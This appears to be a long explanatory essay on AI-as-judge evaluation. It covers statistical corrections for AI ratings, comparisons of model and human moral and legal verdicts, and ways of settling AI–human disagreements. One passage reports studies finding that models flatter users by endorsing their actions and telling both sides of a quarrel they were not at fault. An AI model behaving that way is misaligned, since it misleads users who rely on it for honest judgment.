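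### What are the AI ratings worth?

Once people have rated a random sample of the system's answers, they already provide an unbiased estimate. The AI ratings are useful only if they make it more precise. Both corrections fit one formula:

estimate = human average + weight × (AI average on all items − AI average on human-rated items)

The additive correction uses a weight of 1. As Fiedler shows, the error-rate correction is equivalent to a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, which is why it turned the AI's three-point rise into 12 points. A weight of 0 ignores the AI. If AI ratings are unlimited, the random error depends on the weight as follows:

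variance of estimate = variance of (human verdict − weight × AI verdict) ÷ number of human ratings

The table applies this to the original chatbot. The last column shows how many human ratings each method needs to be as precise as 200 human ratings without any AI:

| Method | Weight | Standard error with 200 human ratings | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 0 | 2.8 points | 200 |
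| Additive, best weight | 0.44 | 2.7 points | 178 |
| Additive | 1 | 2.9 points | 213 |
| Error-rate | 4 | 8.0 points | 1,600 |

The plain additive correction is slightly less precise than using the human ratings alone, and the error-rate correction is far less precise. Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds generally for pass-or-fail verdicts when samples are large and the AI judge is imperfect, with the best-weighted additive correction the most precise of the three and the error-rate correction the least precise.

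The best weight is the covariance between the human and AI verdicts divided by the variance of the AI verdicts, here 0.04 ÷ 0.09 = 0.44. With that weight:

variance with the AI ÷ variance without it = 1 − correlation²

The correlation in the example is 0.33, so using the AI ratings reduces the number of human ratings needed by about 11%. A correlation of 0.50 would reduce it by 25%, and one of about 0.71 would halve it.

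These savings assume unlimited AI ratings, but ten AI-only items for each human-rated one already give 91% of the maximum saving, and a hundred give 99%. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found the same diminishing returns in product search. The study estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant, using 30 human-rated queries and 60,000 rated by Claude 3 Sonnet. The AI ratings reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 18 more human-rated queries would have. Using only 3,000 AI-rated queries gave nearly the same precision. Rating all 60,000 cost $946, so rating 3,000 would have cost about $47.

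In the Arena data, the AI verdicts seem to have added little or no precision to the human votes. Chen and colleagues used 41 to 49 human votes per pair of models. Their 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best-weighted correction, 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain additive one, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the error-rate correction. The usual formula for human votes alone gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26, narrower than all three. A large gain was never likely because the AI judges were poor at predicting these votes.

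Researchers also have to estimate the best weight from the human ratings. In large samples, the weighted correction is never less precise than human ratings alone, but with very few human ratings, a bad estimate of the weight can make it less precise. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore requires at least 15 human-rated items.

### Using AI scores to choose what people rate

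Researchers can get much of the same benefit without estimating a weight. In the chatbot example, they could ask people to rate 180 random answers from the 90% that the AI passed and 20 from the 10% that it failed, then average the two human pass rates, weighted 90 to 10. This prevents the human sample from containing too many or too few AI failures by chance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it also reduces the number of human ratings needed by 11%.

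Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this approach with graded AI scores. They sorted items into ten groups by score and had people rate the same share of each group. In their main tests, adding the best possible correction of the kind they studied reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. Collecting more human ratings from some groups than others sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when the AI was confident about items on which people's verdicts varied.

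### A confidence interval for the error-rate correction

The error-rate correction is imprecise because it depends on two error rates that the researcher knows only from a small sample. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that includes this uncertainty. Let a be the AI's pass rate on N items and h the corrected human pass rate. Let p be the share of human passes that the AI passes and f the share of human fails that it fails, measured on n₁ passes and n₀ fails. Then:

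variance = [a(1 − a) ÷ N + h² × p(1 − p) ÷ n₁ + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f) ÷ n₀] ÷ (p + f − 1)²

The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, with small adjustments for limited samples. For the chatbot, p + f − 1 is 0.25, so the last division multiplies the variance by 16. The interval runs from about 64% to 96%, compared with 74% to 86% for the 200 human ratings alone.

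A better judge can reverse this result. If people pass half the answers and the judge is equally good at recognising passes and fails, the error-rate correction beats human ratings alone when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, and none was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

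They also suggest choosing how many human passes and fails to include. In the chatbot example, using 131 passes and 69 fails would reduce the standard error from 8.0 to about 7.5 points. But a researcher doesn't know which answers people will fail until people have rated them, so finding 69 fails would take about 345 ratings. Choosing the mix is therefore mainly useful when labelled examples already exist.

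### A limit for judges no better than the system

AI judges would be most valuable for testing the newest models, which people find hard to evaluate, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the judges' value there is limited. Suppose a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on a model's answers are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers are. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is then at most 0.5. Even with unlimited AI ratings, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

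For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge rates at most 90 of them correctly. The judge then makes at least 10 mistakes, as many as a judge that passes everything. The most useful such judge fails all 10 bad answers but also 10 good ones. Its verdicts have a squared correlation of 0.44 with the true ones, so using it saves 44% of the human ratings. As bad answers become rarer, the largest possible saving approaches 50%.

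Most judges save far less than the best case. The judge in the chatbot example is right on 82% of answers, slightly more than the system's 80%, so the limit doesn't apply to it. It still saves only 11%. Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a verdict increased the savings a little.

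The maximum share of human ratings that an AI judge can save rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system it rates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to three quarters of the human ratings. When nearly every answer passes, however, a judge can agree with people 90% of the time by chance, as in the kappa paradox, and save no human ratings.

### Rankings and bounded error rates

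Leaderboards rank many models, and their human votes are rarely a simple random sample. For example, a site may show users more comparisons between closely ranked models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the weighted additive correction to this case. The method divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would show that pair, and weights the AI's predictions separately for each pair.

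The method reports a range of possible ranks for each model. If 4 of 30 models are clearly better than a given model and 10 are clearly worse, its rank is between 5 and 20. These ranges can be very wide when they are based on human votes alone. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's range was 1 to 29.

In simulations, using AI predictions cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. But Sargent and colleagues prove that a site can't phase out human votes on a pair of models unless its AI judge is perfect. If people's preferences vary and the chance of showing them that pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of the pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate as the site collects more data.

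Error rates estimated from few human ratings are unstable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that addresses this problem. It searches for the human pass rate and the two AI error rates that best explain all the data, while keeping each error rate within a plausible range. In the chatbot example, the AI fails 12 of the 40 answers that people fail, or 30%. The method's default range for that rate would be about 23% to 39%.

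The default is a 75% interval, so it will exclude the true rate fairly often. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in exchange for less random error. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version whose error rates vary with the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human ratings.

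### What the corrections assume

The simple formulas require the human-rated items to be a random sample. Suppose the researcher instead asks people to rate 100 answers that the AI passed and 100 that it failed. People would pass about 84 of the first group and 40 of the second, or 62% overall, while the AI's pass rate in this sample is 50%. The additive correction would add the 12-point difference to the AI's overall pass rate of 90%, giving 102%, and the error-rate correction would give 147%. The researcher can still use this sample by weighting the two human pass rates by the shares of all answers that the AI passed and failed, which gives 0.9 × 84.4% + 0.1 × 40% = 80%.

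The researcher also has to use the same judge and prompt for the human-rated items and the rest. If a provider updates the model partway through, the measured bias may no longer apply. The researcher can then reuse the existing human ratings and have the new judge rate both the human-rated items and the full set.

Finally, both corrections treat the human ratings as the target. If people pass 80% of the answers because they miss errors that an AI judge catches, the correction treats the AI's better verdicts as bias and removes them. The result also depends on how the researcher combines human ratings. If 60% of people would pass each answer and 40% would fail it, a correction based on one rating per answer estimates a pass rate of 60%, while one based on the majority votes of large panels estimates 100%.

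## Do matching moral and legal verdicts rest on the same reasons?

Two judges can give the same verdict on every item in a test and still follow different rules. In the bio-energy example, Rater 2 preferred the same headlines as the AI judge, but chose them because they sounded more scientific rather than because they dealt with the ethics. Any measure that compares only verdicts counts this as agreement. The difference would show up on a new item, such as a scientific-sounding headline that ignores the ethics.

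A legal experiment gives a fuller example. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn wrote several versions of a war-crimes appeal, which Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, later gave to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judge has to uphold or reverse a military commander's conviction. An earlier ruling (the precedent) supports either the conviction or its reversal. The defendant either deeply regrets the violence and works for reconciliation, or shows no remorse and mocks the tribunal. Suppose one judge follows only the precedent and another follows only sympathy:

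| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judge who follows precedent | Judge who follows sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | Upholds | Upholds |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | Reverses | Reverses |
| Sympathetic | Conviction | Upholds | Reverses |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | Reverses | Upholds |

If a test contains only the first two kinds of case, the judges always agree, and adding more such cases wouldn't tell them apart. Cases in the last two rows can distinguish them. If each judge departs from their own rule 10% of the time, a single verdict on one of these cases favours the rule that predicted it by 9 to 1. Three verdicts on different cases, all matching the same rule, favour it by 729 to 1.

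High agreement between two judges is weak evidence that they follow the same rule if the likely rules give different verdicts on only a few items. If two rules differ on only 5 of 100 items, two judges will agree on the other 95 even if each follows a different rule perfectly.

### Asking for reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts, and the reasons for them, from people and seven models on 500 short moral cases, 100 in each of five areas. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of cases, and people matched one another on 88%.

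In three of the areas, raters chose their reasons from a list. For everyday cases, anyone who judged an action wrong picked one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. The overlap between two raters is the number of principles both picked, divided by the number that at least one of them picked. If one rater picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. Where raters could pick only one reason, the table gives the share of matching choices. Its last column covers all seven models, including four smaller open ones.

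| Reason given | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main verdict on an excuse for not doing a duty | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models often reach the same verdicts as people but on different moral grounds. Much of the contrast between 89% agreement on verdicts and an overlap of 0.35 on principles comes from the measure, because there are only two possible verdicts but many combinations of the ten principles. Two people's choices of principles overlap by only 0.42 on everyday cases and 0.27 on duties. In all four rows, the overlap between a person and a model is 83% to 89% of the overlap between two people.

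Some difference remains, and random variation in the leading models' answers is unlikely to explain it. A judge who always gave people's most common reason would match a random person more often than another person would, like the majority judge in the earlier example of the rude reply. The leading models are more consistent with one another than people are, yet the models as a group match people less often than people match one another. However, the open models are less consistent than people in the last two rows of the table, so the leading models may be closer to people than it suggests.

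People and models differ most clearly on excuses. In one case, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people labeled it irrelevant, while all the models labeled it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

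The toll-booth excuse is arguably both irrelevant and wrong, but raters could choose only one main description. People and models might therefore accept both reasons but choose different ones. This explanation is less convincing for the case of someone who refuses to walk the dog because they walked it yesterday. All the people called this excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong.

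The figures for what people deserve are weaker evidence. Choosing "deserved" or "not deserved" almost repeats the verdict, so a mismatch may only mean that the verdicts differed. All the human figures also depend on five people with a broadly Central European background.

The paper's kappas could mislead a reader into thinking that the leading models agree with people much more than people agree with each other. The kappas are about 0.85 between the leading models and the human majority, and 0.755 between people. But the published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.22 for the models and 0.51 for people. If chance agreement were 0.51 for both, the models' kappas would be only 0.76 to 0.77.

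### Reasons that leave out the cause

The reasons that people or models state may not be what produced their verdicts. *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports that when US federal judges decided the war-crimes appeal, the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendants' personal characteristics, which seemed to be the most important influence, so comparing those reasons with a model's would have missed it.

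Written reasons can still contain some information. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave 91 law students the same appeal as the judges. Unlike the judges, the students responded to the precedent rather than to sympathy. Their written reasons and the way they moved through the documents also differed from the judges'.

An experiment that changes one feature of a case gives better evidence, because it shows what alters the verdict whatever the judge says about it. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version of the appeal and compared it with 31 of the judges and the 91 students. The differences and effect sizes in their paper imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

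| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o and the students "formalists", who follow the law and disregard everything else, and the judges "realists", who also respond to other considerations. GPT-4o responded to the precedent and hardly at all to sympathy, but it still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal. This may reflect a general tendency to uphold. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so even a strict formalist could have rejected it.

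The evidence about the judges is weaker than the labels suggest. Sympathy for the defendant affected their decisions almost only when the precedent supported conviction. Each version of the case had about eight judges, so a few different votes could change this result. GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full texts were too long for it, so its material differed somewhat from the judges'.

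### A car accident and a cap on damages

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) made a second comparison using a more ordinary case and a newer model, GPT-5. The case came from an experiment with 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). A passenger is badly hurt while a friend is driving, and a court values the pain and other non-economic harm at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

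Wyoming courts must use the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends live. The accident always happens in one of the two states while the friends live in the other. The researchers also varied whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic.

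GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more sympathetic person. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and only older models without built-in reasoning did worse than the judges.

Posner and Saran suspect that many judges wanted to avoid the cap, which would leave the passenger with a third of the assessed damages. The judges applied Kansas law in 31% of cases, although the designers' answer was Kansas in 46%. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary by Klerman and Spamann that Lutzi (2023) published, also reports a bias towards plaintiffs, but adds that judges in South Dakota tended to use the law of the place of the accident. The table compares the two explanations with the designers' answer. Its last column averages the two versions with different sympathetic parties, using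 the rates implied by Posner and Saran's results.

| Court and place of accident | Designers' answer | Law of the place | Avoid the cap | Judges who chose Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Kansas | Kansas | Nebraska | 33% |
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | Nebraska | Nebraska | Nebraska | 88% |
| South Dakota, accident in Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 64% |
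| South Dakota, accident in Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 74% |

No single rule fits the judges' verdicts. They departed most from the designers' answer when a South Dakota court considered an accident in Nebraska, but both explanations predict that judges would choose Nebraska there. The explanations' predictions differ when the accident is in Kansas, and most judges then chose whichever state the designers considered correct, so the law seems to have had some influence.

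Researchers could test the cap explanation with a new case in which neither state caps damages and the states' laws differ only on a technical point. Judges who had been avoiding the cap would then have no reason to depart from the law.

### Better law or worse judgment?

On one reading, GPT-5 does the job better than the judges because it applies the law the same way every time. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School, 2026) reports Posner's view that some judges in the accident experiment made factual or legal errors.

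On the other reading, GPT-5 misses something that judges rightly weigh. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on non-economic damages, and judges may reasonably think it unjust to deny a disfigured passenger full compensation. Legal realists argue that such departures from the rules help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. Posner suggests that AI models learn the law's "official story" from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. Law students also follow the rules closely, and Posner doubts that people would want them as judges.

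Which of these readings is right depends partly on which state's test the judge had to apply. South Dakota's test is open-ended, and Posner and Saran are not certain that it requires the law of the friends' home state. The designers may therefore have scored a legitimate use of discretion as an error. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for discretion, yet about a third of the judges who had to apply it avoided the Kansas cap. Their decisions are harder to defend as applications of the law, even if the result seems fairer.

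GPT-5's perfect score is little evidence of its values. The 200 runs cover eight versions of one dispute, each with an answer that the designers considered clear. They don't show whether GPT-5 would apply a clear but cruel rule, or what it would do if the law left a choice. Contract law often leaves one, since a company may be allowed to break a contract and pay damages. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that a firm or court that picks a model for legal work is in effect choosing among competing philosophies of contract, and advises checking high-stakes advice with several systems. If that is right, models that all follow a clear rule may still differ where the law leaves a choice.

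### Surveys of moral values

Moral surveys cover many more situations than a single court case. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, divides moral intuitions into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenarios from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with the average ratings from a US sample in a 2015 study.

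The models and the US sample ranked the six areas in roughly the same order of severity. But the models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The difference was largest for loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

The differences go in both directions, so overall strictness can't explain them, but the results still don't show which value does. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which AI companies train models to respect. The employee who jokes about the company is disloyal but candid. A model that gives honesty a lot of weight might give the joke the same low rating as a model that gives loyalty little weight. Scenarios in which disloyalty doesn't involve honesty would separate the two explanations.

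Kirgis also warns that the study has few questions and only one human sample, and that it can't show which stage of training caused the differences. In earlier surveys, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives valued the foundations more equally. A model far from the national average could therefore be close to many individual Americans. A matched human baseline would show whether the model is further from the average than a typical respondent.

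The trend with capability may also depend on the test. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people chose whom a driverless car should spare. The dilemmas varied features such as age, species and the number of lives, so researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to apply them more rigidly than people did. This could be partly because the models' choices varied less at random.

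Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) repeated the comparison with 52 models in *Large-Scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. Among open models, larger ones made judgments closer to people's, the opposite of what Kirgis found. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer.

### Who was wrong in a quarrel?

Models and people have also judged the same everyday conflicts, many from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave more than 10,000 of these stories to seven models. The models' verdicts differed substantially from the forum's. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models agreed little with one another, so there was no single AI view to compare with the human one.

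Models also tend to take the side of the person they are talking to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deception or manipulation. This gap alone doesn't show whether models have more lenient moral standards or are favouring the user.

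Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *ELEPHANT* by presenting the same conflict from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. Not every conflict has a guilty party, but the study included some in which one person had wronged the other. A stable standard, even a lenient one, should not depend on who tells the story, so this result is much better evidence that the models side with the user than a higher approval rate would be.

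### Tests that separate the reasons

A gap in verdicts shows that an AI and a group of people differ on the tested items, but a claim about their values must also predict their verdicts on other items. Researchers can test such a claim by writing down what each possible rule predicts, then choosing cases where the predictions differ. In the toll-booth example, two different reasons led to the same verdict, but they would lead to different verdicts if the driver instead said, "No, because this stolen car has a working toll tag." A judge who asks only whether the excuse is relevant should accept it, since the driver doesn't need cash, while a judge who responds to the theft should reject it.

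People and the AI should judge the same variations. If adding the theft makes 10% of people and 80% of models reject an excuse they would otherwise accept, the models give the theft more weight in that situation. A broader claim requires several different stories, because a model may be reacting to one unusual detail. Running a single story hundreds of times shows only how stable the model's response to that story is.

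Researchers should also observe what the AI does when nobody has asked it for a moral verdict. Kirgis cites Nunes and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers about which values matter were inconsistent with their ratings of specific scenarios. The advice models give in ordinary conversations may differ from both. For example, a model could rate deception as very wrong in a survey and still reassure a user who has just described deceiving a partner. Finding the same priority in surveys, altered cases and ordinary conversations would be much stronger evidence of a value than finding it in only one of them.

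## When an AI and a person disagree, how can one find out who is right?

An AI judge that is right where people are wrong scores lower for it. Suppose people label 1,000 yes-or-no items and get 900 right. A judge that makes no mistakes agrees with them on 900, so its measured accuracy is 90%, while a judge that copies every human mistake scores 100%:

| AI judge | True accuracy | Agreement with the human labels |
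|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Makes mistakes unrelated to people's | 90% | 82% |
| Makes the same mistakes as people | 90% | 100% |

Agreement can rise above 90% only if the judge repeats some of the human mistakes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem in medicine. If researchers treat an imperfect reference test as perfect, they count every disagreement as an error by the new test. The new test can then look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests err on the same patients.

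To find out who was right, researchers need adjudication, which means settling a disagreement by a further source. The best source depends on the item:

| Source | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or calculation | Mathematics, physics, logic, code | The question itself may be faulty |
| More time or evidence | Routine labels, claims about a text | The reviewer may repeat the first mistake |
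| Later events | Forecasts, diagnoses | Slow, and the verdict may change the outcome |
| Blinded experts | Essays, peer reviews, legal analyses | Experts disagree and can share a bias |

None of these settles a dispute over values, where an adjudicator can only add another opinion.

### Redoing the calculation

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied both the problems and the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Nearly all the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a program can compare the AI's answer with the expert's.

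OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched the AI's. This is good evidence that the AI was right, because the experts could find the faulty step in their own work without having to trust the AI.

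The review started from the AI's apparent failures, so it could have missed cases where the AI and an expert made the same mistake. This is unlikely to matter much here, since two unrelated mistakes in a long calculation rarely produce the same wrong number. But solvers can make the same mistake if they rely on the same source. On one four-dimensional problem, two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas from a paper that are valid only in five dimensions. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more plausible.

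### More time, more evidence or later events

Many human errors are slips that a second look can correct. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what each of more than 10,000 pieces of text revealed about the speaker. An expert then relabelled a set of cases chosen mainly because the annotators and an AI had disagreed. When the annotators gave a label, it was usually correct, but for many attributes they had missed about half of the cases. For example, they did not mark the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Because mistakes are concentrated in disputed cases, the annotators probably missed a smaller share overall.

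No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments, reports similar slips. Its judges see two pieces of children's writing and choose the better one. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, April 2026) reports that two people make the same choice about 85% of the time, and that the AI agrees with people 82% to 83% of the time. Christodoulou reads the biggest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most happen because a person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting. This is the company's own review, and it gives no counts. A reviewer who knows which choice was the AI's may also favour it.

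The biggest disagreements may not be typical either. If every pair of essays has a right answer, and each judge has a fixed error rate and makes mistakes independently, then two people who agree 85% of the time would each be right about 92% of the time. An AI that agrees with them 82.5% of the time would be right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than a person, even if people's mistakes cause most of the biggest disagreements. The essay study that the University of Cambridge reported was less favourable to AI, but it used the official marks as the standard, so it can't show which of those marks were wrong.

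Later events can settle disputes about forecasts and diagnoses. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* compared rapid tests with a laboratory test. When the results conflicted, the researchers used antibody results, further laboratory tests, and hospital and death records to decide who had been infected. Waiting for later evidence works less well when the judgment affects what happens next. If a bank refuses a loan because an AI predicts that the borrower will default, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid it.

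### Blinded experts and peer review

Researchers often ask experts to judge reviews of scientific papers without knowing which came from an AI, because no calculation can show whether a review is good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays specialists well, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

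Claude reviewed each paper under two conditions: with only the manuscript and the guidelines given to the human reviewers, and with web search and a prompt written for the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews on the topics relevant to each paper, and former journal editors judged a sample of pairs. The AI reviews were better than the human reviews on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

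An AI judge may simply prefer AI writing. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The editors' blind verdicts are useful further evidence because they don't depend on an AI's preferences. But the study didn't measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

King and Worthington also cite a contrary result. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. The two studies used different human reviewers and different measures, so both results could be correct. A review can raise more varied points than another and still be less accurate.

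Experts can judge individual criticisms more easily than whole reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

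That comparison favours the AI in one respect. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms of a paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average, so the AI could leave out its weaker points. The AI reviewers still made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. King and Worthington may have found the opposite because they used a newer model, or because they compared it with all the human reviewers rather than only the top-rated one for each paper.

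Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, also used a cardiology journal's final decisions as a standard. AI reviews matched the journal's accept-or-reject decision for 67.5% of 40 manuscripts, and the majority of human reviewers matched it 71.9% of the time. The editors had presumably read the human reviews before deciding, so those reviews could have influenced the decisions they were judged against. The decisions may also have been wrong, and all the rejected papers have since been published. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at a major AI conference in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

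In a separate part of the cardiology study, two blinded editors gave the AI reviews an average of 13.2 out of 14 for quality and the human reviews 11.4. An AI can therefore write reviews that editors rate higher without being better at predicting the editors' decisions.

### The bias from reviewing only disagreements

Adjudication takes time, so researchers often review only the items on which the AI and the human label differ. This makes the AI look too accurate. Suppose an AI and a person are each right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no items, and a perfect referee settles every disagreement:

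| Errors they share | Disagreements | AI errors the referee finds | AI's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 90 | 91% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The AI's true accuracy is 90% in every row. The referee never sees the errors that the AI shares with the person, so those errors count as correct answers. In the first row, replacing the referee with a coin toss for each of the 180 disagreements would favour the AI about 90 times and also give it an apparent accuracy of about 91%.

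Medical researchers use the term "discrepant resolution" for rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against using it to estimate accuracy. In the FDA's example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Settling the other nine cases with a definitive test raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on seven of the patients they agreed on, so the new test's true accuracy was only 96.4%.

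Reviewing the disagreements can still show who is *more* accurate. When two judges agree on a yes-or-no item, they are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in how many items they get right comes from the disagreements. In the FDA's example, the new test was right on eight of the nine disputed patients and the older test on one, so the new test was right on seven more patients overall. The review can't show how many patients each test got right in total. The actual totals were 212 and 205, but 219 and 212 would also fit the review's results.

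The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. With 50 shared errors, 5.6% of the 900 agreements are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about five or six errors. The estimate of the AI's accuracy would usually be within about four percentage points of the true 90% with a sample of 100, and within about two with a sample of 300. Even if a sample of 100 contained no errors, there could still be as many as about 25 among all 900 agreements. The referee shouldn't know which items are disputed or which verdict is the AI's.

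A sample made up only of hard cases can make an automatic scorer look less accurate than it is overall. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a scorer's positive verdicts were right 67% of the time on 81 hard cases, but 96% of the time (23 of 24) in a representative sample.

### How many benchmark labels are wrong?

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) shows how the bias can enter a published result. People reviewed cases in which GPT or Gemini disagreed with human labels about whether a text contained hallucinations. After the review, GPT's accuracy on one dataset rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Many of the original labels may well have been wrong, but the new figures rest on the assumption that the label was right whenever both models agreed with it.

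*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 disputed items and found that many of the models' apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes. On that basis, GPT-4o's accuracy would be 91%, but the paper called this conclusion premature because it hadn't checked the items on which the annotators and the models agreed.

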